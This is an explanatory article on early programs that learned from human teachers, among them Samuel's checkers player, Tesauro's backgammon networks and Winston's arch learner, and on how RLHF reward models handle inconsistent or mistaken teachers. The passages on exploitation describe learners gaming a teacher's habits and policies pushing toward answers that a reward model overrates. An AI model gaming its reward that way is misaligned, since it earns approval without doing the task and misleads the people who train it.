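# Programs that learned from human teachers before deep learning, and what RLHF found again

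## How a program can learn from a person, and what can go wrong

In machine learning from human teachers, a program improves by using what a person does, such as the moves they play against it, the examples they pick out, the tasks they demonstrate or the approval they give. That person is the program's teacher, whether or not they mean to teach. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers player that learned partly from the recorded moves of experts. Until the mid-2010s the programs were small. Most stored what they had learned in tables, logical descriptions, decision trees or weighted sums, and a few used small neural networks. Then deep learning, which uses networks of many layers and far more data, became the dominant approach. The best-known way of learning from people is now reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers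 use to shape how chatbots such as ChatGPT answer. The people who teach these systems still contradict themselves and make mistakes, so the older work on unreliable teachers is relevant to RLHF too.

### Turing's child machine

The proposal to educate a computer is older than any of these programs. At the end of the paper that introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could play the game well. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with so little mechanism that a programmer could easily imitate it.

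Turing proposed to teach the machine partly by punishment and reward. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He added that this does not assume the machine has feelings. *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948, had already discussed educating simple machines this way. In 1961 Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a learner of this kind from 304 matchboxes. Each box stood for one position in noughts and crosses and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. An operator drew a bead at random to choose the move, added beads of that colour if the machine won, and took the bead away if it lost.

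Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. The child would receive many blows before learning the poem. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as orders in a symbolic language, which the machine would first learn to obey through rewards and punishments.

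Turing made two other remarks in the same pages that matter for what came later. He wrote that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil, and he described learning as a search for "a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". A pupil can satisfy a teacher without doing what the teacher wanted. Turing did not discuss that case, and in one of his examples the machine even stores, as an established fact, that everything the teacher says is true.

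### What the signals tell a learner, and what they leave out

Besides reward, a program can learn from a human opponent in a game. Each reply shows what a person would do in that position, and the result shows whether the program played well enough to beat that person. But the result doesn't show which move decided the game, and the program can win with bad moves if the opponent is weak.

A teacher can also choose examples, showing the learner one structure that is an arch and another that is not. The choice carries information, because a teacher who picks a counterexample that is almost an arch is pointing at the difference. But the teacher doesn't state the reason for the choice, and the learner has to assume there was one. Labeling is similar, except that the teacher takes the items as they come, for example by marking each email as spam or not. A label gives the right answer for one item,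 without showing why it is right or how close the decision was.

Demonstrations give a program more information. If someone flies a simulated plane while a computer records the controls, the recording shows what to do in every situation that comes up during the flight. But a competent pilot rarely gets into trouble, so the recording contains few examples of how to recover from it. It also doesn't show which steps matter and which are the pilot's quirks.

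A teacher who gives a reward tells the learner how good its last action was, but the learner has to find out whether another action would have been better. The teacher can instead compare two attempts and say which is better, but this doesn't tell the learner how much better it is or whether either attempt is good.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes these signals in common terms by treating each one as a choice. In a rating, the teacher chooses one number from a range. In a comparison, the teacher chooses one of two attempts, and in a demonstration, one course of action out of all the possible ones. The options the teacher passes over also carry information, so a single demonstration can convey a lot because it leaves out an enormous number of alternatives.

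It is also why people should find it hard to demonstrate the same thing twice. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, argues that demonstrations will tend to be less consistent because the person picks from a vast space of possible behaviour, and that comparisons of behaviour the person has just watched will probably be the most consistent. This expectation is based on how the signals work, and the survey did not measure it.

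There is also a mathematical argument for comparisons. Suppose that the teacher's goal is a weighted sum of features of a course of action, and that the learner has to work out the weights. A perfect demonstration rules out all weights under which some alternative from the same starting point would score higher. A comparison can involve any two courses of action, including two that start in different places. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons ranging over the whole space of behaviour therefore leave fewer possible weights than demonstrations do. A single demonstration still gives more information than a single comparison, because it places a course of action above all its alternatives at once. The proof also treats every answer as a hard constraint, so it assumes that the teacher never ranks a pair the wrong way round.

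### Inconsistency, error and exploitation

Real teachers sometimes rank pairs the wrong way round. To see the different ways this can happen, suppose a parent gives a child a coin whenever the child's bedroom is tidy, and by "tidy" the parent means that everything is in its place.

**Teacher inconsistency** means giving different signals for the same situation. For example, the parent pays on Monday although some books are lying on the floor, but refuses on Tuesday when the same books are still there. The term also covers two parents with different standards, even if neither is wrong.

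**Teacher error** is a signal that is wrong given the teacher's own goal. If the parent is on the phone one evening and misses a dirty plate on the desk, the error is random, because the parent would have seen the plate on another evening. But the parent also always judges the room from the doorway and can't see under the bed from there. Giving a coin for a room with clothes under the bed is a systematic error, and it will recur as long as the parent judges from the doorway.

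Soon the child is pushing everything under the bed. The child is now **exploiting a teacher's habit**, which means using a pattern in how the teacher gives signals to get more approval without doing the task better.

The parent who inspects from the doorway is perfectly consistent but can still be wrong. Repeated inspections help when errors are random, but not when the parent misses the same thing every time. If the parent misjudges one room in ten at random, tidy rooms still earn a coin nine times in ten and untidy rooms only one time in ten, so the difference is clear over a month. But a thousand inspections from the doorway provide no more information about the floor under the bed than one does.

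Exploitation can also happen without any error. If the parent pays a coin for each act of tidying, a child can empty the drawers and refill them three times in an evening and collect three coins, all for real tidying. The learner doesn't have to be cunning either. If it repeats whatever has earned a reward, and clothes that end up under the bed by accident once earn it a coin, it can develop a habit of putting them there.

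Inconsistency is also easier to detect than systematic error, because a researcher can ask the same person the same question again. Measuring a systematic error requires an independent reference to compare the answers with, as Metz and colleagues point out, and there is often none when human judgement is the only source of reward. The systematic errors they list include a preference for text that is long or sounds expert.

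### Policy, reward and discount factor

Several of the older systems, and RLHF, use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the **reward**, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The **policy** is the rule that connects each situation with an action, or with the probabilities of several actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and one possible policy is to run the heater whenever the temperature is below 70°F.

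An action may lead to reward only much later, so the learner also needs a rule for weighing later reward against immediate reward. The rule uses a **discount factor**, a number from 0 to 1 usually written as the Greek letter gamma. A reward that arrives *n* steps from now is multiplied by gamma to the power *n*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value; with 0.5, it keeps about 0.1%. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts.

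The discount factor affects which choice is best. One coin at every step forever, starting now, is worth 10 coins in total at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 coins at 0.99. A single prize of 50 coins for finishing the job is therefore worth more than the endless supply of coins at 0.9, but less at 0.99. So whether the child with the drawers should keep emptying them depends partly on how far ahead the child looks.

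### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF the learner is a language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues. The situation is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the model itself. After this training alone, a model tends to continue the user's text when the user wanted a question answered. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the procedure that became standard for changing this. It applied the procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The teachers were about 40 contractors, and the procedure had three steps.

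The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a **reward model**, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well people would like the answer.

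A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links the numbers to the choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the exponential is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the probability that a person chooses A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 73 people in 100 choose A, training sets the gap at about one point.

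The formula allows for people to choose inconsistently, but it can't distinguish between sources of disagreement. A hundred people who each choose A over B 73% of the time produce the same gap in scores as 73 people who always choose A and 27 who always choose B. The formula also treats systematic errors like real preferences. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer one a point higher.

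In the last step the model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. No person rates anything at this stage, because the reward model stands in for the contractors. It is only an approximation of them, and a policy that pushes hard enough for a high score may find answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, here the one trained on demonstrations. In simplified form, training maximises

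r(answer) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was, the penalty on that answer is about 2.3β. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point and a small one gives it more freedom to chase the score. There is normally no discounting, as Lambert explains, since the reward model scores the answer as a whole.

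The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That is a large effect for so little teaching. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries about as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no replies. Even if the contractors had ranked nine answers for every prompt, all the rankings together would have carried as much information as about 610,000 such replies, or about 76 kilobytes. Turing's limit on what reward and punishment can teach also applies here, and most of what the model could do had come from the text of its first training and the written demonstrations.

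Developers have since added more stages. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RLHF mainly shapes style, tone and other qualities that a program can't check in this way.

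## Samuel's checkers player and the experts it imitated

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, relied on people to teach his program checkers (draughts), although a program can in principle learn the game without a human teacher because a computer can tell who has won. Checkers experts advised him on what the program should look for on the board, human opponents played against it, and it imitated moves from the published games of masters. He had a first program running in 1952 and one that learned in 1955, and he showed it on American television in February 1956. Over the following decade he had to decide how much the program should rely on opponents who played badly and books that could be wrong.

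In checkers, the pieces move diagonally and capture by jumping over an enemy piece. An ordinary piece, called a man, moves only forwards until it reaches the far side of the board, where it becomes a king and can also move backwards. A player loses when they cannot move, usually because they have no pieces left.

### Scoring a position and remembering it

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that following every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of moves. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. The score was a weighted sum:

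score = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + w₃ × f₃ + …

Each f measures one side's advantage over the other in some feature of the board, such as how many squares a side can move to or whether it still guards its back row. Each w is the weight on that feature. Samuel himself fixed the weight for having more pieces, and counted a king as worth one and a half men. This set the program's goal. He pointed out that with the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play giveaway checkers, in which the aim is to lose, better and better.

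To choose a move, the program worked backwards from the scored positions. It assumed that it would pick the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent would pick the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +5 and −3, and another allows replies that lead to +1 and +2. The first move is worth −3 and the second +1, so the program plays the second.

The simpler of Samuel's two learning methods was **rote learning**. The program stored positions it had met in play, with the scores its look-ahead had given them. If it always looked three moves ahead and a search ended at a stored position, the stored score already reflected three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could store the new score too, and a later game could extend it further.

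Early attempts failed because the program scored quick and slow wins the same. With two kings against one, every path led to a win, so it did not favor the most direct moves. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for every move it passed back through, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. A discount factor has the same effect. The program accumulated about 53,000 positions, learned to imitate master play in the opening and avoided most of the obvious traps in the endgame. Its middle game stayed poor because positions there rarely repeat. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

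### Opponents who play badly

Samuel's second method changed the weights. Apart from the count of pieces, the program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and replaced those that proved unhelpful. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. Alpha played against people and practised against Beta, which took over Alpha's weights when Alpha won. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move Alpha away from a bad formula.

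Alpha had nothing to test its formula against except the formula itself. Samuel got round this by using the fact that a look-ahead score is normally more reliable than a score for the position on the board, since it takes account of what can happen next. Alpha saved its score for the board at one turn. At its next turn it looked ahead and calculated

delta = later look-ahead score − earlier score

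A positive delta suggested that the earlier position had been better than the formula indicated. Alpha then shifted weight towards the features that had counted in the position's favour and away from those that had counted against it. A negative delta had the opposite effect. Alpha based these changes on a running record of how often each feature's sign agreed with delta's, so a single delta normally moved the weights only a little. A delta that involved winning or losing a piece counted double, and one that made victory or defeat almost certain counted four times.

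But a position can also improve because the opponent has blundered. Suppose Alpha scores a position at +2, mostly because it guards its back row. The opponent then leaves a piece open to capture, and at the next turn Alpha's look-ahead score is +10. Delta is +8, so the back-row guard gets credit for a gain it did not cause. Against a weak opponent, this can happen repeatedly.

In Samuel's first series of tests, 28 games between Alpha and Beta, Alpha reached roughly the level of a better-than-average player, but it learned erratically. Samuel identified several causes, one of which was that Alpha often drew the wrong lesson when Beta made bad moves. A person who played badly would have misled Alpha in the same way.

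To remedy this, Samuel made smaller corrections when delta was positive. If the earlier score had been above zero, Alpha now adjusted only the features that had counted against it. If the score had been below zero, Alpha adjusted only those that had counted in its favour. When delta was negative, it still adjusted every feature that had contributed. The asymmetry makes sense because an opponent's mistake normally improves Alpha's position, while a decline is probably due to Alpha's own formula or choice of move.

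Samuel also began requiring Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta adopted its weights. Previously a single win had been enough, but Alpha might have won by chance, or by building an early lead with better weights than it had at the end of the game.

In the first 28 games of a new series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. The learning was much more stable, though perhaps slower at the start. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the two remedies, because Samuel had also changed other things, including how often new features entered the formula, and he began the second series with features that had done well in the first. A programming error also stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights for part of the series, so Alpha was sometimes beating an out-of-date opponent. The smaller corrections also mean that the program learns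 less than it could when Alpha has really underrated a position, because delta is positive then too.

### Learning from the books

Masters make fewer blunders than casual opponents, and checkers had a large library of their games. In their obituary *Arthur Samuel*, McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990) name *Lee's Guide to Checkers* as one source. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes a program that learned from about 250,000 positions from master play. The program went through each recorded game from one side and then the other, comparing the move it preferred with the book move. It then adjusted its formula and made the book move regardless, so that it kept following good play. It could process 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about one a minute in a real game.

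Most of the games were draws. When a game had a winner, Samuel used only the winner's moves, which kept out many of the worst mistakes. Even so, the method treated the book move as the only correct one. He acknowledged that this was sometimes false, because there may be several good moves or the book may be wrong. He argued that the program would still approach the best formula its features allowed if it saw enough moves, the books were usually right and each adjustment was the right size. His argument holds for random errors, but not for systematic errors that the masters shared.

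To measure agreement with the books, Samuel took all the legal moves the masters had passed over. L is the number that the program rated below the book move, and H is the number that it rated equal to or above it. Then

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

Suppose there are nine legal moves, and the program rates six below the book move and two above it. C is then (6 − 2)/8, or 0.5. C ranges from −1, for a program that always puts the book move last, to 1, for one that always puts it first.

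C is easier to interpret as a percentage. The program agrees with the master in a share L/(L + H) of comparisons, which equals (1 + C)/2. In the example, this is six out of eight, or 75%. Researchers now measure the accuracy of reward models the same way, as the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred.

Samuel had introduced the measure in 1959 as a test, and by 1967 he was also using it to train the program. For each feature, he counted how many of the moves the masters had rejected scored lower than the book move and how many scored higher. He then calculated C from these counts and used it as the feature's weight. He did this separately for six phases of the game. Guarding the back row, for example, had a weight of 0.36 in the second phase and 0.81 in the fifth.

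Within a phase, a weighted sum gives a guarded back row the same value whatever else is on the board, although the guard may matter far more when the opponent also controls the centre. Samuel addressed this weakness with the **signature table**, which built on a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. This method divides the features into small groups and stores a separate value for every combination of their values within a group. A table for three features that can take 3, 5 and 7 values therefore has 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 entries. In the version that Samuel tested most fully, nine such tables fed into three larger ones, which fed into a final table that gave the score.

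The tables learned from the same books, in a way that allowed for disagreement between experts. If a position offered *n* moves besides the book move, the program added *n* points in favour of the combination that the book move produced, and one point against each combination that the other moves produced. Samuel chose this weighting because another authority might recommend one of the other moves. Suppose that two experts choose different moves from the same nine, and that every move produces a different combination. Each expert's choice gets eight points for it and one against, so its value is (8 − 1)/(8 + 1), or about 0.78. A move that neither expert chose gets −1. If every vote had counted equally, each recommended move would have had one point for it and one against, and so a value of zero.

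Samuel compared both methods on the same book moves, looking only one move ahead unless a capture was pending:

| Method | Final C | Comparisons that agree with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.26 | 63% |
| Signature tables | 0.48 | 74% |

The weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, while the tables kept improving until about 175,000. Since both had the same teachers, the masters' errors can't explain the gap between 63% and 74%. A weighted sum of those features could not express some of what the masters were doing. The causes of the remaining 26% disagreement are much harder to identify. Some of these disagreements were probably between equally good moves, some came from mistakes in the books, and others came from mistakes by the program.

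The program scored the master's move above the alternative in 74% of comparisons, but it would choose that move less often, because one overrated alternative is enough to displace it. On a test set of 895 moves, the signature tables gave the book move the highest score, with no ties, only 38% of the time. In another 26% of cases, exactly one other move scored as high or higher. Samuel thought two moves were often equally good, so he added these figures and estimated that the program would play an acceptable move about 64% of the time without looking ahead. With look-ahead, it followed the books much more often.

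### The champion and the local player

Samuel tested the book-trained weighted sum in a 1965 match against Walter Hellman, the world champion. Hellman won all four games played by mail, and the program drew one hurried game played in person. Samuel reported that it could not yet outplay the masters. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built the champion checkers program Chinook, gives a different account in his 1997 book, in a passage reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He writes that the program played four games each against Hellman and the challenger Derek Oldbury at their 1966 title match, and lost all eight. The two accounts may describe separate occasions.

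The program's fame rested on a single game it won in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's publicity called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players, and McCarthy and Feigenbaum's obituary of Samuel said Nealey was the reigning state champion, ranked fourth in the nation. Schaeffer checked the record and found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. Nealey had not played in the US championship or other leading events, and had apparently made his reputation by beating local players.

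Schaeffer also analyzed the game with Chinook. The position was a draw until Nealey moved the last guard off his back row and gave the program a free king. The program later weakened its own back row in the same way, which gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it. Nealey wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending. In a rematch by mail the following year, he won one game and drew the other five.

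The program won because Nealey blundered, so the win is weak evidence of its strength. Nealey's commentary was not a reliable guide to its play either, because he had lost. Exaggerated accounts of the match nevertheless helped spread the belief that computers had mastered checkers, and according to the University of Alberta, most researchers ignored checkers for the next 25 years.

### Moves without reasons

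Samuel expected that signature tables, with more training, would far outperform the weighted sum. In 1980 he began a third paper, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, in which he admitted that this had never happened. The program started promisingly, but even players who were not masters discovered its limitations and led it into lines of play where it did very badly. He could not see at the time how to fix this and, under pressure of other work, gave up.

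He did not say what those limitations were, but the books are a plausible part of the explanation. Masters rarely enter bad positions, so their games contain few examples of what to do in one. In 1967 Samuel knew that some entries in his tables were still empty after 100,000 book positions, but he took comfort in the thought that combinations missing from the books would also be rare in play. That is reasonable if opponents play like masters, but not if an opponent seeks out positions the program handles badly. Testing agreement with book moves can't reveal this problem, because the test lacks those positions too.

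A hint of this had already appeared in 1967. Samuel had written that exploiting an opponent's weaknesses has little place in a game where both players can see everything, and that his program could ignore it. An anonymous reviewer disagreed, arguing that strong players set distant goals and steer towards them before the opponent notices. In a footnote, Samuel conceded that the evidence supported the reviewer. The masters who had beaten the program had all asked searching questions about it, while good players who failed to win usually seemed in awe of it and didn't try to understand it.

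By 1980 Samuel also thought that the program had learned from its teachers in the wrong way. People learn from their own experience and by watching experts, but they also learn from experts' explanations of their thinking, which his program never had. When its choice differed from the master's, it had to credit or blame all its features more or less indiscriminately, because the book didn't show which of them had decided the move. He called its progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method.

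The experts may not have been able to supply what was missing. In 1967 Samuel described some of the best players in the world as "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words", at least in words that he as a programmer could use. He also noticed that the better the player, the more confused and intuitive their approach seemed. In his 1980 paper, Samuel promised a way to use experts' reasoning, but the unfinished draft stops before describing it.

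### A teacher who only has to choose

Gerald Tesauro met the same difficulty in backgammon a few years later. Two players race their pieces around a board by rolling dice. They can block each other's path, and can send a lone enemy piece back to the start by landing on it. The dice create too many possible continuations for a program to search deeply, so it depends heavily on how well it judges a position.

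Tesauro and Sejnowski, in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained a neural network on 3,202 positions. Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves from −100 to +100. He could not score all of the roughly 20 legal moves in every position, so he scored a few and left the rest blank. The researchers skipped most of the blank moves during training and gave the others random scores that leaned negative, reasoning that a move the expert had ignored was probably bad. The best network won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, while a similar network trained without the random scores won about 45%. The network also beat Tesauro 11–9 in a 20-game match, but it made at least one serious blunder in nine of the games, and the researchers attributed its win to lucky dice.

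Tesauro then stopped giving scores. He argued in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989) that experts don't naturally think in numbers, but look at the available moves and pick one. He therefore played both sides of 400 games and recorded his moves without comments. From each choice, the network learned that the position after his move was better than the position after any other legal move. With 20 legal moves, each choice gives 19 comparisons.

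A network that learns to compare positions might be inconsistent. It could rank A above B, B above C and C above A, or choose a different position when the two swap places. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two identical halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on which number is larger. Numbers have a consistent order, so the network's preferences do too, even if the teacher's don't. The Bradley-Terry scores of a reward model in RLHF are consistent for the same reason.

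In the largest and hardest category of positions, the new network chose the same move as Tesauro 65% of the time, up from 58% for a network trained on scores. It had only about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 in the older one. The complete program's share of wins rose from 59% to 64% against Gammontool, and from an estimated 35% to about 42% against Tesauro himself. It blundered less often, and he could now understand why it made the blunders it did. Learning from comparisons may not explain all of the improvement, because the new method also dropped the random scores and used a simpler description of the board.

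This work led to Neurogammon, which learned by comparison from expert games and also used some features that Tesauro had designed by hand. Tesauro (1989) reported in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that the program won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament in any game.

### What the expert could not teach

This approach seemed to have a limit. Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989) wrote in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* that a student who learns only from a teacher's instructions cannot surpass the teacher, "except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance". Tesauro soon had a way to test what a network could do without the teacher.

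Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, had a network play both sides of backgammon, starting from random weights. The network estimated each side's chances of winning. Training pushed its earlier estimates towards the new one after every move, and towards the actual result at the end of the game. The method descends from Samuel's delta, but it anchors the estimates to the final result, whereas Samuel used only a fixed value for the pieces. For comparison, Tesauro trained identical networks on his own preferred moves in more than 15,000 positions.

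On a set of 500 test positions, the networks trained on expert choices agreed with the expert more often than the self-taught networks did. But the best self-taught network played better. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, compared with 59.4% for the best expert-taught network, and it won 55% of 10,000 games against that network. A researcher who measured only agreement with the teacher, as Samuel's C does, would have picked the weaker player.

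Tesauro suggested two reasons. First, a network that imitates an expert can pick up the expert's consistent mistakes and "arbitrary stylistic preferences", and a test based on the same expert's choices rewards it for doing so. Second, the expert-taught networks had copied a patient, blocking style that often led to complicated positions they could not evaluate. The self-taught network played less like an expert, but it had trained on the kinds of position its own style produced. The second reason resembles what went wrong with Samuel's program, except that the expert-taught networks reached the difficult positions through their own style of play, without an opponent steering them there.

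The experiment did not isolate the effect of the teacher, though. The best self-taught network had played 200,000 games, far more than one person could record, so some of its advantage may have come from the amount of practice. Its opponent's only human teacher was a strong player, but not among the world's best.

Better evidence of a systematic error comes from TD-Gammon, a stronger program that combined self-play with the hand-designed features of Neurogammon. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a single piece to a valuable point and risking a hit. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the program preferred to separate the two pieces at the far end of the board. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out both choices thousands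 of times, and slotting did worse. A few leading players tried the alternative and did notably well with it in tournaments. Within three years slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

TD-Gammon had supplied both the idea and the analysis, so the tournament results matter as a separate check. The experts agreed almost unanimously on slotting, so a program trained on their games would have learned to slot even if it was a mistake. TD-Gammon could find the error because who wins a game of backgammon doesn't depend on expert opinion. By 1995 it was close to the level of the best human players, and in its latest series of 40 games it lost to Robertie by a single point.

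Self-play can also go wrong in ways that a human teacher would prevent. Dice force a backgammon program into a wide variety of positions, but Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program that plays only itself may explore a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself. He noted that researchers had already seen such failures in Go, as Samuel had in checkers.

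## Winston's arch learner and the teacher who must choose examples well

Samuel's program was given the moves that masters had made but not the reasons for them, so it had to spread the credit over all its features. In 1970 Patrick Winston, a doctoral student at MIT, finished a program that avoided this difficulty by relying on a more helpful teacher. The teacher showed it structures made of toy blocks, one at a time, and told it which were arches. The teacher chose each non-arch to have only one flaw, so the program could take that flaw as the reason it was not an arch. Winston described the program in his thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*.

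### Learning what an arch is

The program worked from a description of each scene as a network, in which every block was a node and the links between nodes stood for relations such as "supports" and "touches". Other links recorded each block's properties, such as its colour or shape. In an arch, two upright bricks, the pillars, both supported a third.

*A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) describes the procedure. The first example must be an arch, and its description becomes the program's model. The program then compares each new structure with the model and lists the differences. If the new structure is also an arch, the differences can't matter, so the program loosens the model to allow them. If it isn't an arch, at least one difference must matter, so the program tightens the model. The program displays the result after every step, and the teacher continues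 until satisfied.

In a later lecture at MIT, Winston worked through this sequence:

| What the teacher shows | Arch? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Two pillars supporting a white brick | Yes | Takes this as its first model |
| The same blocks, but the pillars don't support the top | No | Adds that the pillars must support the top |
| An arch with its pillars pushed together | No | Adds that the pillars must not touch |
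| An arch with a red top | Yes | Allows a red or white top |
| An arch with a blue top | Yes | Allows a top of any colour |
| An arch with a wedge on top | Yes | Allows a brick or a wedge on top |

Winston called the two structures that were not arches **near misses** because their descriptions differed only slightly from the model. The first near miss lacked two links, one from each pillar to the top. The program treated them as a single kind of difference and made both links compulsory. The example showed only that an arch can't lose both supports at once, so an arch with its top balanced on one pillar was still possible. The program went slightly beyond its evidence, which is reasonable if the teacher removed the supports to teach something about supports.

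The program also had to decide how far to loosen the model. After a white top and a red one, it allowed only those two colours. Winston assumed that red, white and blue were the only colours, so when the program saw a blue top, it removed the colour requirement. For shapes it used a hierarchy in which bricks and wedges are blocks, blocks are toys, and toys are physical objects. Given a brick top and a wedge top, it generalised only to "block", the narrowest category that covered both. If it had gone up to "toy", a toy car resting on two pillars would have counted as an arch.

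Winston contrasted this with neural networks, which need thousands of examples and learn very little from each. His program learned something definite every time.

### What the teacher has to get right

Suppose the first non-arch the teacher shows has its top on the ground and its pillars touching. Either difference could disqualify it, or perhaps only the two together. Porter explains that the program used rules of thumb to pick the most promising change, and backtracked if a later example contradicted it. But Winston relied mainly on the teacher, who was allowed to use only near misses as negative examples. A program can also often pair the blocks of two structures in several ways, so Winston expected the teacher to present examples so similar that the right pairing was clear.

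Whether a structure is a near miss depends on what the program has already learned, so the order of the lessons matters too. If a structure with a blue top and touching pillars comes straight after the first arch, it differs from the model in both colour and contact, and the program can't tell which difference stops it being an arch. After the red and blue arches, colour no longer counts as a difference, and the program learns from the same structure that pillars must not touch. The teacher therefore has to keep track of the program's current model, and the program helps by displaying it. Turing, by contrast, had expected a teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine.

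A learner can manage without carefully ordered examples, but it has to do more work. In the same lecture, Winston described a program that received drawings of two groups of trains all at once and had to find what distinguished them. It started with a description of one train in the first group and searched for ways to loosen that description so that it covered more of the first group and none of the second. The answer was that every train in the first group had a short car with a closed top. The arch program could skip most of this search because, as Winston put it, it had "a teacher who's eager for the student to learn".

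An eager teacher can still make a mistake. Suppose the teacher shows the arch with the red top and accidentally says it isn't an arch. The only difference is the colour, so the program concludes that colour matters. A recorded class from the same course, MIT OpenCourseWare's *mega recitation 7 near misses arch learning*, describes this step with lamps. If every lamp so far has been blue and a red one is labelled a near miss, the program may require lamps to be blue. It would do so even if the label were wrong.

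The program then has no good way to recover. When the teacher later shows a red arch with the correct label, the program can backtrack and look for a different explanation for the earlier non-arch, but there was only one difference to choose from. It has no step for checking whether a label is wrong. The opposite mistake is just as harmful. If the teacher calls the collapsed structure an arch, the program learns that support is optional. The program can learn so much from a single near miss because it treats every label as correct, including the wrong ones.

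### Felicity conditions

Kurt VanLehn, a researcher at Xerox, thought that schoolchildren also depend on how their teachers choose and arrange examples. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, compared a series of lessons to a conversation. Speakers follow unspoken rules that help their listeners. For example, someone who mentions "the theory" expects the listener to know which one, while "a theory" signals a new one. Linguists call such rules **felicity conditions**, and VanLehn proposed three for lessons in arithmetic:

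- A lesson introduces at most one new branch of a procedure, such as what to do when a column needs borrowing.
- The examples in the lesson are correct examples of what it is meant to teach.
- The lesson shows all the work. When pupils first add 3 + 4 + 5, the teacher writes down the intermediate 7, and only a later lesson lets them keep it in their heads.

New branches need a limit because a learner that may use "or" as often as it likes can fit any set of examples by listing them. It could define an arch as this structure, or that one, or the next, and never have to generalise. But a learner that forbids "or" can't learn procedures that treat different cases differently. VanLehn's pupils add a branch only when a new lesson begins, so the boundary between lessons gives them information that the examples alone do not.

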